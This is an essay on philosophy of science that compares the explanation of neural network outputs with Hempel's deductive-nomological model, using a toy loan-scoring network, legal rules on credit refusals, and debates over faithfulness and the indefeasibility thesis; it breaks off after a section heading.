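# What makes an explanation of a neural network's output meaningful, compared with deductive-nomological explanation

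## What there is to explain in a network's output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Banks use such networks to score loan applicants, and chatbots run on very large ones. Once training has set the weights, anyone who has them can calculate exactly what the network computes from a given input. People affected by an output still ask why the network produced it, and a research field called explainable AI tries to answer them.

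Much of the debate in philosophy of science about what counts as an explanation goes back to Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model of the 1940s. In this model, explaining a fact means deducing it from true premises, including at least one general law. A network's output seems to fit the model easily, since it follows by arithmetic from the weights and the input. But the arithmetic usually doesn't help people understand the output, and philosophers disagree about whether it explains the output at all.

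### From input to output

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, max(0, z), keeps a positive total z and replaces a negative one with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Their values feed other units and do not leave the network.

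Developers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes a standard procedure, supervised learning. Developers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers. For a loan network, a pair might be a past borrower's finances and whether the borrower repaid. The developers hold some pairs back and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's predictions on the remaining pairs are close to the correct answers. They then use the held-back pairs to test whether the network also does well on cases that played no part in training.

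A toy example shows the parts at work. Suppose a bank has a network with three inputs: an applicant's income x1 and debt x2, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and the applicant's month of birth. It has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 3)

The first is the amount by which income exceeds debt, or zero if it doesn't. The second is the amount by which debt exceeds 3. The network combines them into a score,

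s = h1 − 2·h2 − 1

and the bank approves the loan if s is at least 0. Birth month has a weight of zero, so it never makes any difference.

An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 has h1 = 5 − 4 = 1 and h2 = 4 − 3 = 1, so s = 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the bank refuses the loan.

### Knowing every weight

Real networks are much bigger, and their size causes much of the difficulty. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They had every weight and could compute any internal value, but they wrote that nobody they knew felt they understood how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

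They think the problem is that the trained network is hard to compress. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No similarly small set of rules makes a player unbeatable at Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, seemed closer to Go. At the time, researchers could not readily compress them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

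Researchers have since traced parts of the computation in much larger networks, but the basic complaint still applies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the study of networks a strange science. Researchers can observe networks exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any internal value. Physicists look for mathematics that fits their observations, whereas people who study networks start with the mathematics and run experiments to find out what it means.

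Size can't be the only problem, though. The loan network's arithmetic fits on one line, but an applicant who reads "1 − 2 − 1 = −2" still has to work out whether her income or her debt led to the rejection, and how far she was from approval.

### Which question, and about what

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. If someone asks why a window shattered, the shattering is the explanandum, and "a rock hit it" is an explanans. For a network, the explanandum is usually that it gave a certain output for a certain input. In the example, the explanandum is that the input (5, 4) produced a refusal.

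"Why this output?" is easy to confuse with "How does the network behave in general?", which concerns the whole function. For the loan network, the general question has a complete answer. An applicant with a debt of 3 or less needs an income at least 1 higher than the debt. Beyond a debt of 3, each extra unit of debt raises the required income by 3. Nobody with a debt above 5 can get a loan, because the required income would be above the top of the income scale.

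As Räz observes, anyone who knows the answer to the general question can deduce the answer to every particular one, including that an applicant with a debt of 4 needs an income of 7. Nobody can hold the general answer for a large network in mind, which is one reason to ask about single outputs. Practitioners call an explanation of one prediction local and an explanation of the whole model global.

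Räz also warns against confusing what a person wants explained with what the explanation draws on. People sometimes argue that explanations for applicants can ignore a network's internal workings because applicants have no interest in them. But an applicant who cares only about why she was refused may still need an explanation that mentions the weights, or how training produced them.

Why the network is accurate is a different question, and the formulas for h1 and h2 don't explain it, because accuracy depends on how borrowers behave. If everyone the bank turned down would have repaid in full, the network would be a bad one, even though its arithmetic would be the same. A more general question is why large networks often do well on new cases. Many have so many adjustable numbers relative to their training data that one would expect them to fit the peculiarities of that data and fail elsewhere.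 When Räz wrote in 2024, there were promising proposals but no satisfactory explanation.

The accuracy question already involves facts outside the network, and people do confuse explanations of a model with explanations of the world. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) distinguish a narrow sense of explainable AI, which aims to explain the AI itself, from a broad sense that also includes explaining any real-world patterns the AI has learned. Their example is AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists learned a great deal from its predictions about what structures exist, but the predictions did not supply a mechanism that would explain why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig think explanation methods can help close such gaps, provided that scientists test the explanations as they would any others.

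In the loan example, "debt above 3 counts double against the score" describes the network, while "people with debts like yours often default" describes people. Either could be true without the other. US lending rules require the first kind of explanation. The official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires a lender that relies on a credit-scoring system to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. If the age of the applicant's car was one of them, the lender must name it, even when the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

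### Two ways to fail an applicant

Suppose the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 asks the bank why it refused her, and a clerk replies, "Because of the weights." That is true, but it is also true of every other decision the network has made, so she learns nothing about her own case.

A friendlier clerk replies, "Because the bank dislikes risk." The applicant can easily understand this answer, but no unit in the network measures risk, and the bank's attitudes may not have affected the weights. She might go home and look for a guarantor, which would not change her score because the network has no input for guarantors.

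Each of the two replies fails a different requirement. An explanation of an output has to be based on what the network actually did with the input, and it has to give the person who asked for it information she can use. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, but it is hard to meet both in the same few sentences.

Courts have faced the same two problems. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear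 signs that this information was false, since the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to CK on each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also required the explanation to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied". The Court based its reading partly on a comparison of the law's different language versions. "Meaningful" in English, like its German counterpart, can suggest both that information is intelligible and that it has some value, while the Dutch and Portuguese versions put more weight on usefulness. The Court treated these senses as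 complementary.

The American rule is more explicit. Under the CFPB regulation, a lender may not explain a refusal merely by citing its "internal standards or policies" or by saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score. Telling her that −2 is less than 0 amounts to saying that she missed the score. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the friendlier clerk's explanation would fail too.

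### Grounded, faithful, informative, plausible

An explanation is grounded if it is about a specific input and output and is true of the network's mapping from one to the other. For example, "With your debt of 4, approval requires an income of 7, and yours is 5" is grounded because it correctly describes what the network does with these numbers, even though it leaves out how the network computes the result.

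A faithful explanation must match the network's steps as well as its outputs. Suppose someone says that the loan network works out a minimum income, which is either the debt plus 1 or three times the debt minus 5, whichever is larger, and then checks whether the applicant's income reaches it. That description gives the right verdict for every applicant, but it is false as an account of the computation, because the network never calculates a minimum income. It calculates h1 and h2 and combines them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction. In their terms, an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model has behavioural faithfulness, while explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate values match too. Other writers use "faithful" for either, so readers often need to check which sense is meant when a method is called faithful.

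Whether an explanation is informative depends on who is asking. It must let that person do something further, such as predict another output, change this one or contest it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as always being for an audience, in a language and for a purpose. The sentence about an income of 7 is informative for the applicant, but an engineer who suspects that the 2 in front of h2 should have been a 1 would learn more from the bare arithmetic.

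An explanation is plausible, finally, if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this contrast central to their account and thought that confusing the two was dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, describe a network that detects cancer from irrelevant marks on a scan. The explanation highlights likely-looking tissue instead, so the doctor trusts the prediction for the wrong reason.

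An explanation of a network's output can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered to the network's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions as a result. The highlights help people predict when the network has erred, yet everything they imply about which words mattered is false. Asking people to rate explanations won't expose the problem, because if they could already tell how the network worked, they would not need the explanation.

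Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one network to describe a language model's internal state in English and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pick out the right state and still be wrong about what that state does. Other parts of the training keep the English fluent, which makes the descriptions easy to believe.

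An explanation of a sizable network's output usually cannot be both complete and easy to understand. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which is too complex for anyone to understand. Simplifying it removes detail, and philosophers and engineers disagree about what to give up. Those closest to Hempel put truth and valid deduction first, and some of them accept the full computation as an explanation even if nobody can follow it. Others put groundedness first and require an explanation to say what would have changed the output, or put faithfulness first and require it to describe the internal mechanism correctly. Still others judge an explanation by the understanding it gives the person who asked. In its principles for explainable AI, the US standards institute NIST asks separately that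 an explanation be meaningful to its recipient and that it be accurate.

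## The deductive-nomological model and the counterexamples to it

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out to describe how the sciences answer questions that begin with "why". They did not claim the basic idea as their own. John Stuart Mill, for one, had already written that people explain a fact by stating the law of which it is an instance. Hempel and Oppenheim added an exact description of the argument that such an explanation contains:

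C1, C2, …, Ck (statements of particular conditions)

L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

Therefore, E (the explanandum)

The Cs and Ls together make up the explanans. Strictly speaking, E is a sentence describing the event, since only a sentence can follow from other sentences. "Nomological" means roughly "to do with laws".

### An example in full

A chunk of ice floats in a beaker of water at room temperature, with part of it above the surface. One might expect the water to rise as the ice melts, but the level stays where it was. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), outlined the explanation, which comes out like this with the premises written in full:

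C1: This piece of ice is floating in this beaker of water.

C2: The room is warm, and nobody adds or removes any water.

L1: A floating body displaces liquid of the same weight as itself (Archimedes' principle).

L2: Ice in a warm room melts into water.

L3: Melting does not change a body's weight.

L4: Equal weights of water at the same temperature take up equal volumes.

Suppose the ice has a volume of 100 cubic centimetres, so that it weighs about 92 grams. By L1, it displaces 92 grams of water, or 92 cubic centimetres, and the other 8 cubic centimetres of ice stick out. By L2 and L3, the ice turns into 92 grams of water. By L4, this water takes up 92 cubic centimetres, the same space as the submerged part of the ice did. The level therefore stays the same.

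Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an argument like this. One is that the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, because otherwise the explanans would not give adequate grounds for it.

The explanans must also contain at least one general law without which the deduction would be invalid. Without this condition, "The bubbles grew and then shrank, so the bubbles grew" would count as explaining why they grew. For Hempel, laws also make particular facts relevant to an explanation. If no law connected the temperature of a gas with its volume, the warming of the air inside a bubble would just be something that happened before the bubble grew.

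The explanans must be testable, at least in principle. The first condition already implies this, since checking for an observable fact tests any premises that entail it. Hempel and Oppenheim listed the requirement anyway because some supposed explanations in the natural and social sciences fail it.

Finally, the explanans must be true. If strong evidence were enough, an explanation with good support in 1800 and none in 1900 would have been correct in 1800 and incorrect in 1900, whereas people would normally say that it had never been correct. Hempel later doubted this argument in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), because "correct" can mean either "true" or "well supported". He now distinguished true explanations from those that the evidence supports more or less well. He and Oppenheim had already defined a potential explanation in 1948 as one that meets the other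 conditions but need not be true. The phlogiston theory of combustion, which chemists gave up long ago, still provides potential explanations.

Scientists explain laws by deduction, as they do events. For instance, they deduce from Newton's laws that Galileo's law of falling bodies is very nearly right for short falls. But one can also deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a premise that joins them to Boyle's law of gases. This deduction is valid and its premise is true, yet it uses Kepler's laws to explain themselves. Hempel and Oppenheim raised this case in a footnote and said that they had no solution, so they limited their formal definition to particular events.

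### Explanation and prediction

Someone who had worked through the argument about the ice beforehand could have predicted that the water would not rise. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that every full explanation would allow such a prediction. In their view, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in what people know first. When we explain E, we already know that it happened and look for premises that entail it, whereas when we predict E, we start with the premises and derive it before it happens. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" is therefore incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blown tyre alone.

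This thesis comes from Hempel's view that an explanation enables us to understand why an event occurred by showing that it "was to be expected" given the laws and the circumstances. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later called this nomic expectability, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* also uses. Hempel's example is Galileo's work on projectiles. Gunners already knew that a cannon fires farthest at an angle of 45 degrees, and Galileo explained this by deducing it from his laws of motion. He also deduced that shots fired at angles equally far above and below 45 degrees travel the same distance, which perhaps nobody had observed.

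By 1965 Hempel defended only half of the thesis, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots do not explain the fever. Hempel suggested that the link between the spots and the fever might not be a genuine law, since injecting a little of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease.

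Michael Scriven attacked Hempel's claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Only people who have had syphilis develop paresis, a brain disorder, but most people with syphilis never develop it. According to Scriven, a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by citing syphilis even though nobody could have predicted it. Hempel replied that, by the same reasoning, we could explain why a man won a sweepstake by citing his purchase of a ticket. Something else must distinguish the few patients who develop paresis from the rest.

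Sometimes the outcome is our only evidence for that further factor. Doctors may discover that a man's skin is unusually sensitive to radiation only when he develops cancer after exposure. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and accepted them because anyone who had known of the sensitivity earlier could have predicted the cancer.

### What makes a generalisation a law

Suppose a basket contains only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and general, but Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that it would not explain why an apple taken from the basket is red, because it only sums up facts about individual apples, including the fact that needs explaining.

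Laws, unlike such summaries, also support conclusions about cases that never happened. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure implies that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it that way. Hempel observed that even if every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald, it does not follow that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. He borrowed this test for laws from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

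Hempel therefore ruled out any generalisation that is logically equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. "Everything in the class made up of a, b and c has property P" means only that a has P, b has P and c has P, so anyone who uses it to explain why a has P cites the fact they are trying to explain. Hempel's extreme case was the supposed law that anyone exactly like Hitler in all respects, facing exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia. Only Hitler fits that description, so this "law" just repeats that he decided to invade.

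A statement can be a law regardless of how many actual instances it has. Newton's laws imply how bodies would fall near a sphere with the Earth's density and twice its radius, and Hempel saw no reason to wait until astronomers had found several such spheres before calling this result a law.

The ban on finite lists does not exclude the generalisations about the apples or the school board, because neither lists the individuals it covers. Hempel and Oppenheim had also tried requiring that fundamental laws not refer to particular objects, but a suitable definition can hide the reference. If "ferple" means "either an apple in that basket or a sample of ferric oxide", then "Everything ferple is red" mentions no basket and covers an unlimited range of things, but it is obviously not a law. Hempel and Oppenheim responded by allowing only "purely qualitative" terms, whose meaning does not depend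 on any one object, and conceded that they could not define these precisely. In 1965 Hempel still called the problem "highly recalcitrant", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no account of laws has since won general acceptance.

An explanation can be bogus even if its law is undisputed. Hempel and Oppenheim showed how to "explain" the snow on Mount Everest with the law that all metals conduct heat well. They added the premise "If the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well provided it is metal, then Everest is snow-capped." The premise is true because Everest is snow-capped, and together with the law it entails that Everest is snow-capped. But nobody who accepts the law could verify the premise without first checking Everest. Hempel and Oppenheim changed their formal definition to exclude such cases.

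### When the law is only probable

Many of the laws that scientists use are statistical. Hempel took the case of John Jones, who recovers from a severe streptococcal infection after large doses of penicillin. Penicillin does not cure every such infection, so nobody can deduce the recovery. Hempel called the explanation inductive-statistical. If p(R, S·P) is the probability of recovery for people who have the infection and take penicillin, it runs:

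p(R, S·P) is close to 1

Jones had the infection and took penicillin

Therefore, with near certainty relative to these premises: Jones recovered

The words "relative to these premises" are essential. Jones either recovered or did not, so calling his recovery nearly certain makes sense only if we name the evidence for it.

New evidence can also reverse the conclusion. If Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, another true statistical law may make it very unlikely that he recovers. Two arguments with true premises would then support opposite conclusions, which cannot happen with valid deductions. Hempel therefore required an explanation to take account of everything known about the case that affects the probability, which he called the requirement of maximal specificity. Whether an argument counts as a good statistical explanation then depends on what people know at the time.

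Hempel also wanted the probability to be high, since otherwise we would not have expected the outcome. Salmon disagreed, arguing that if a process is truly random, we understand its unlikely results as well as its likely ones, because there is nothing more to know about either.

### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole 10 metres tall stands on level ground, and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 metres long. This is a good DN explanation of the shadow's length. But the same law, together with the shadow's length and the sun's angle, also entails that the pole is 10 metres tall. These premises are true too, and the deduction needs the law, yet the shadow does not explain the pole's height. So the first condition, deducibility, is not enough even when the others hold, because reversing an explanation often gives a valid deduction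 but usually not another explanation.

Hempel discussed the same difficulty using a pendulum. The time t that a simple pendulum takes for a full swing depends on its length l and on g, the acceleration of free fall:

t = 2π√(l/g)

A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about 2 seconds to swing back and forth. People readily accept that the length explains the time, but not the reverse. Hempel suspected that this is because they think we can change the length at will, and that the time changes as a consequence. He found this unconvincing because we can also change the time at will, by changing the length. As long as the pendulum stays in one place, neither can change without the other.

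That reply depends on the pendulum staying in one place. On a high mountain, where g is slightly smaller, each swing takes longer although the length is the same. The difference is even clearer with the flagpole. Sawing 2 metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but the pole stays the same height when the shadow shrinks towards noon.

Hempel had already argued against requiring the conditions in an explanation to come before the event. He thought one could use Fermat's principle, that light takes the quickest path between two points, to explain why a beam passed through a certain point partly by where it arrived later. He also saw no clear meaning in the idea that earlier events "bring about" later ones. Such a requirement would not resolve the pendulum counterexample anyway, because a pendulum has its length and its period at the same time.

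### Hexed salt and birth-control pills

In an example Henry Kyburg devised in 1965, a witch touches some table salt with her wand, and someone then puts the salt in water. All salt hexed in this way dissolves in water, and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves. In Salmon's version, John Jones regularly takes birth-control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones does not.

Both arguments are valid, have true premises, and would fail without the generalisation. But the salt would have dissolved without the hex, and Jones would not have become pregnant even without the pills. Hempel's second condition, that the deduction must need a law, is therefore too weak. It excludes unnecessary laws but allows irrelevant details within a necessary law.

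"All hexed salt dissolves in water" passes Hempel's tests for a law, though the obvious reply to the counterexample is that it isn't one. It is not a finite list, and it lets us infer that the salt in the cupboard would have dissolved if someone had hexed it and put it in water. Under Hempel and Oppenheim's formal definition, a true universal statement in purely qualitative terms is a law, and so is a universal statement about particular objects that follows from such laws. Since all salt dissolves in water, the statement about hexed salt seems to qualify either way.

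Banning superfluous details from laws would have excluded explanations that Hempel accepted. He noted that the premises about the ice imply a narrower law, that the water level stays the same whenever ice floating in a glass of water melts at room temperature. He allowed that this law could itself explain what happened. Yet the glass is as irrelevant as the witch's wand, since the level would also stay the same in a plastic cup. Salmon concluded that explanations are not arguments, because an irrelevant premise does no harm to an argument but ruins an explanation.

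### Explanations that cite no law

The flagpole and salt examples show that an argument can meet Hempel's conditions without explaining anything. Scriven argued that an explanation can also succeed without meeting them. In his example, you reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the table, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. You can explain the stain completely by describing what you did. Scriven added that a caveman could give the same explanation, and be just as sure of it, without knowing any physics.

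Hempel replied that his models were meant to specify what a complete explanation contains, not to describe how people explain things in conversation. Mathematicians leave steps out of their proofs, but logicians still have good reason to say what a complete proof contains. Similarly, "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" is short for a longer argument whose laws everyone takes for granted.

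Hempel also argued that the word "because" implies that there are laws connecting the knee with the stain. Without that implication, you would only be saying that the knee hit the table, the bottle fell and the ink ran out. He compared a causal claim that leaves its laws unspecified to a note that there is treasure hidden somewhere. If the caveman assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, he is wrong, because mercury is opaque and would not stain the carpet.

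Hempel is right that the caveman can be mistaken. But even if there is a law behind every cause, the law need not be part of the explanation, and people need not grasp it to understand the stain. Hempel granted that doctors and garage mechanics can be very good at identifying causes without being able to state the laws involved, or even believing that there are any. He also treats causation as one event following another according to law. But hexed salt dissolves according to law, even though the hexing doesn't cause it to dissolve.

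Outside physics, it is often unclear whether suitable laws exist. Biologists explain patterns of inheritance with Mendel's law of segregation, under which each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a given sperm or egg cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this law has exceptions. Some philosophers conclude that explanations do not need laws, while others conclude that laws can have exceptions.

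### The accounts that followed

In his 1971 statistical relevance account, Salmon required an explanation to list the factors that change an outcome's probability, which excludes the wand and Jones's pills. His later causal-mechanical account explains an event through the continuous physical processes and interactions that led up to it. For unificationists such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, good explanations derive as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. For James Woodward and other interventionists, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone manipulated its causes. The new mechanists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised. On pragmatic accounts such as Bas van Fraassen's, an explanation answers somebody's question, and the context determines which alternatives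 are under consideration and what kind of answer is relevant.

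## The view that the full computation already explains the output

People who build and study neural networks often assume that accuracy and explainability conflict, because hard problems require complicated networks, and the more complicated a network is, the harder its outputs are thought to be to explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) point out in *What is Interpretability?* that if this is so, and we need an explanation of what a system does to judge whether it is trustworthy, then we are worst placed to trust the most accurate systems. This is odd, because accuracy should count in a system's favour.

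Proponents of this view consider complicated networks just as explainable as simple ones. Anyone with the weights and the input can deduce the output, and they regard that deduction as an explanation in Hempel's sense. The deduction may be far too long for a person to follow, but they think this only shows that people have trouble understanding the explanation they already have.

### Why length makes no difference

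The central claim of Erasmus and colleagues, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. Their argument for deductive-nomological (DN) explanations starts with a fact x that follows from a law L and some observations E. If we replace L with several more detailed laws, L1 to Ln, that jointly entail L, then x still follows from the new laws and E.

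Their example is a steel ball bearing that moves across a table when someone brings a magnet close. A short explanation cites the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A longer one might add the bearing's starting distance from the magnet, the table's friction, the laws of motion and the laws that determine the force on the metal. Most people would prefer the short version, but both deductions are valid, and Hempel's conditions don't limit the number of premises.

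Erasmus and colleagues extend the thesis to three other kinds of explanation. A causal-mechanical explanation that cites more processes and interactions is still causal-mechanical, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues have more trouble with inductive-statistical explanations, because extra information can make the outcome less probable, as it did when Hempel's patient Jones turned out to have a resistant infection. They call the result a worse explanation but still an explanation. Hempel would have disagreed, since he required a high probability. They seem to side with him elsewhere in the paper, writing that if the probability of breast cancer given a mutated BRCA1 gene were lower than it is, one could not cite the mutation to explain a patient's cancer.

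The thesis is also conditional. If something is an explanation, it remains one as it grows. To apply the thesis to networks, Erasmus and colleagues must first show that a network's computation is an explanation, which means showing that it fits at least one of the four models. They try to show that it fits all four, using a network from a hospital.

### A network that reads mammograms

Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer, and radiologists grade density in four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. It has 17 convolutional layers, which pass small grids of weights across the image, and a final layer that turns the result into a score for each category.

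The researchers worked with 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. According to *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, they trained the network on 41,479 of the images and tested it on 8,677 others. Erasmus and colleagues report that in testing it agreed with the radiologists' grades 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% when the choice was only dense or non-dense. When the hospital began using the network routinely, agreement rose to 90% and 94%. Eight radiologists were then reviewing 10,763 mammograms that the network had already assessed, which may account for some of the rise.

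Some agreement would occur by chance. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*, a review of such systems, reports agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.67 on the test images and 0.85 in the clinic.

Suppose the network classifies an image as dense. For a DN explanation, Erasmus and colleagues would list the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers that represent the pixels, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable category. The classification follows from these premises alone. Erasmus and colleagues also list the output as a premise, but that must be a slip, because the conclusion would then follow without any law and the argument would fail Hempel's second condition.

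Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive-statistical model to explain why the network is accurate. Details of the training procedure serve as the statistical laws, and the training images supply the particular facts. Replying to them in *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that they changed the question, since Hempel's model was for individual events. He adds that nobody can explain a single output by citing the network's accuracy. If a reliable cat detector recognises a picture of a cat, saying that "it very probably would" only repeats that the detector is reliable. He also points out that they never say how training details could be laws. He seems right on both points.

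Erasmus and colleagues give a causal-mechanical explanation by describing the image's entry into the network and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between units as interactions. Their new-mechanist explanation treats the units and layers as the parts of a mechanism and signalling as the activity of those parts. The mechanism starts with the input data and ends with a classification. They would stop at the architecture rather than continue down to the computer's circuits, unless the classification turned out to depend on something lower. Páez rejects both kinds of explanation because he denies that a network's arithmetic involves any genuine causes.

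### The loan refusal as a deduction

Nobody could print the DN explanation of a mammogram's classification in a readable form, but the one for the loan refusal is short.

C1: The applicant's income is 5 and her debt is 4.

C2: The bank enters these figures into its network.

L1: For any income x1 and debt x2, the network computes h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − 3).

L2: For any h1 and h2, the network computes s = h1 − 2·h2 − 1.

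L3: The bank refuses every applicant whose score is below 0.

Therefore, the bank refuses the applicant.

L1 gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. L2 then gives s = 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the refusal follows from L3. All the premises are true and testable, and the deduction fails without the general premises. Anyone who had worked through the deduction beforehand would have predicted the refusal, as Hempel required. The only condition in doubt is whether L1 to L3 are laws. Erasmus and colleagues require a law of nature or a "law-like proposition", and they count a network's function as one. In their smallest example, a network learned to output the absolute value of any number. The function |x| serves as the law, and together with the input −1 it explains the output 1.

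Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of a network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation" of its output. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they accept that this explanation is valid and that one exists for every network and input. But they do not think it is a good explanation, because it is highly complex and treats each input separately, without unifying the cases.

### Turning one explanation into a clearer one

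Erasmus and colleagues can agree with all of this, because they separate having an explanation from understanding it. Many philosophers hold that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation plus something else. Henk de Regt argues that scientists must also find the theory behind the explanation intelligible, meaning they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Michael Strevens argues that they must grasp the explanation, and that grasping is a psychological state. Whether someone meets such a condition depends partly on the person. The engineer who built the mammogram network may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not, and students often repeat explanations correctly before they understand them.

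It is plausible that all understanding requires an explanation, but this does not refute philosophers who think that an explanation must help its audience understand. The claim is compatible with their view that every explanation produces understanding. Erasmus and colleagues therefore need a separate reason to leave the audience out, and the best one they offer is practical. If we distinguish explanation from understanding, we can tell whether people lack an explanation or have one they cannot follow, and these problems have different remedies.

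When people can't follow an explanation, Erasmus and colleagues propose interpretation, which means using the original explanation to produce one that is easier to understand. They sort interpretations by three distinctions, and the loan network can illustrate all three.

An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the statement of what it explains. Their example is an explanation that refers throughout to a variable v. Someone who finds out that v stands for white tissue on the scan can replace every "v" with "white tissue". Similarly, someone who had deduced "s = −2" from "x1 = 5" and "x2 = 4" could replace the letters with "score", "income" and "debt", including in the conclusion. A partial interpretation keeps the explanandum but changes how it is derived. "With a debt of 4, approval requires an income of 7, and hers is 5" still explains the refusal,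 but from different premises. One can also keep the premises and look for a shorter deduction, as a mathematician might with a proof so long that only a computer can check every step.

Whether an explanation is global or local depends on what one compares it with. An explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of the same facts. For positive numbers, the function |x| reduces to x, so someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler function. Similarly, for applicants with a debt of at least 3 and an income no lower than their debt, the two hidden units drop out and the score is

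s = x1 − 3·x2 + 5

For our applicant this gives 5 − 12 + 5 = −2, as before. The formula also shows that each extra unit of debt lowers the score of people like her by three points, which is hard to see in the original.

The remaining distinction is how closely the new explanation matches the old one. An isomorphic interpretation matches it exactly but takes a different form. For example, the rule about minimum incomes gives the same verdict as the network for every applicant. An approximative interpretation matches it only roughly. "The bank wants an income of at least twice the debt" gives the correct verdict for our applicant, but it would reject someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, whom the network would approve.

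Researchers often approximate a network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a tree can match a network as closely as anyone likes, but that a close match to a useful network tends to require a very large tree. Cutting the tree down makes it easier to read but less accurate. The trade-off they rejected for explanation therefore does apply to understanding, as they acknowledge.

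Approximation also creates a problem for Erasmus and colleagues. They require a DN explanation to be a sound argument, with true premises, and the rule about twice the debt is false of the network. An approximative interpretation of a DN explanation is therefore not itself a DN explanation by their standard. Páez calls the requirement of truth factivity. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that approximate explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the network perfectly would just be the network again. Erasmus and colleagues could fix the problem by adding a margin of error to the premises, but someone would first have to establish that margin. If the network's score is never more than 1 above an approximate score, and the approximate score is −3, a refusal follows from true premises.

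Even an exact interpretation can lose the steps of the computation, and Erasmus and colleagues do not require an interpretation to preserve them. The minimum-income rule, for example, is only grounded, whereas the derivation is faithful.

### The flagpole and the hexed salt return

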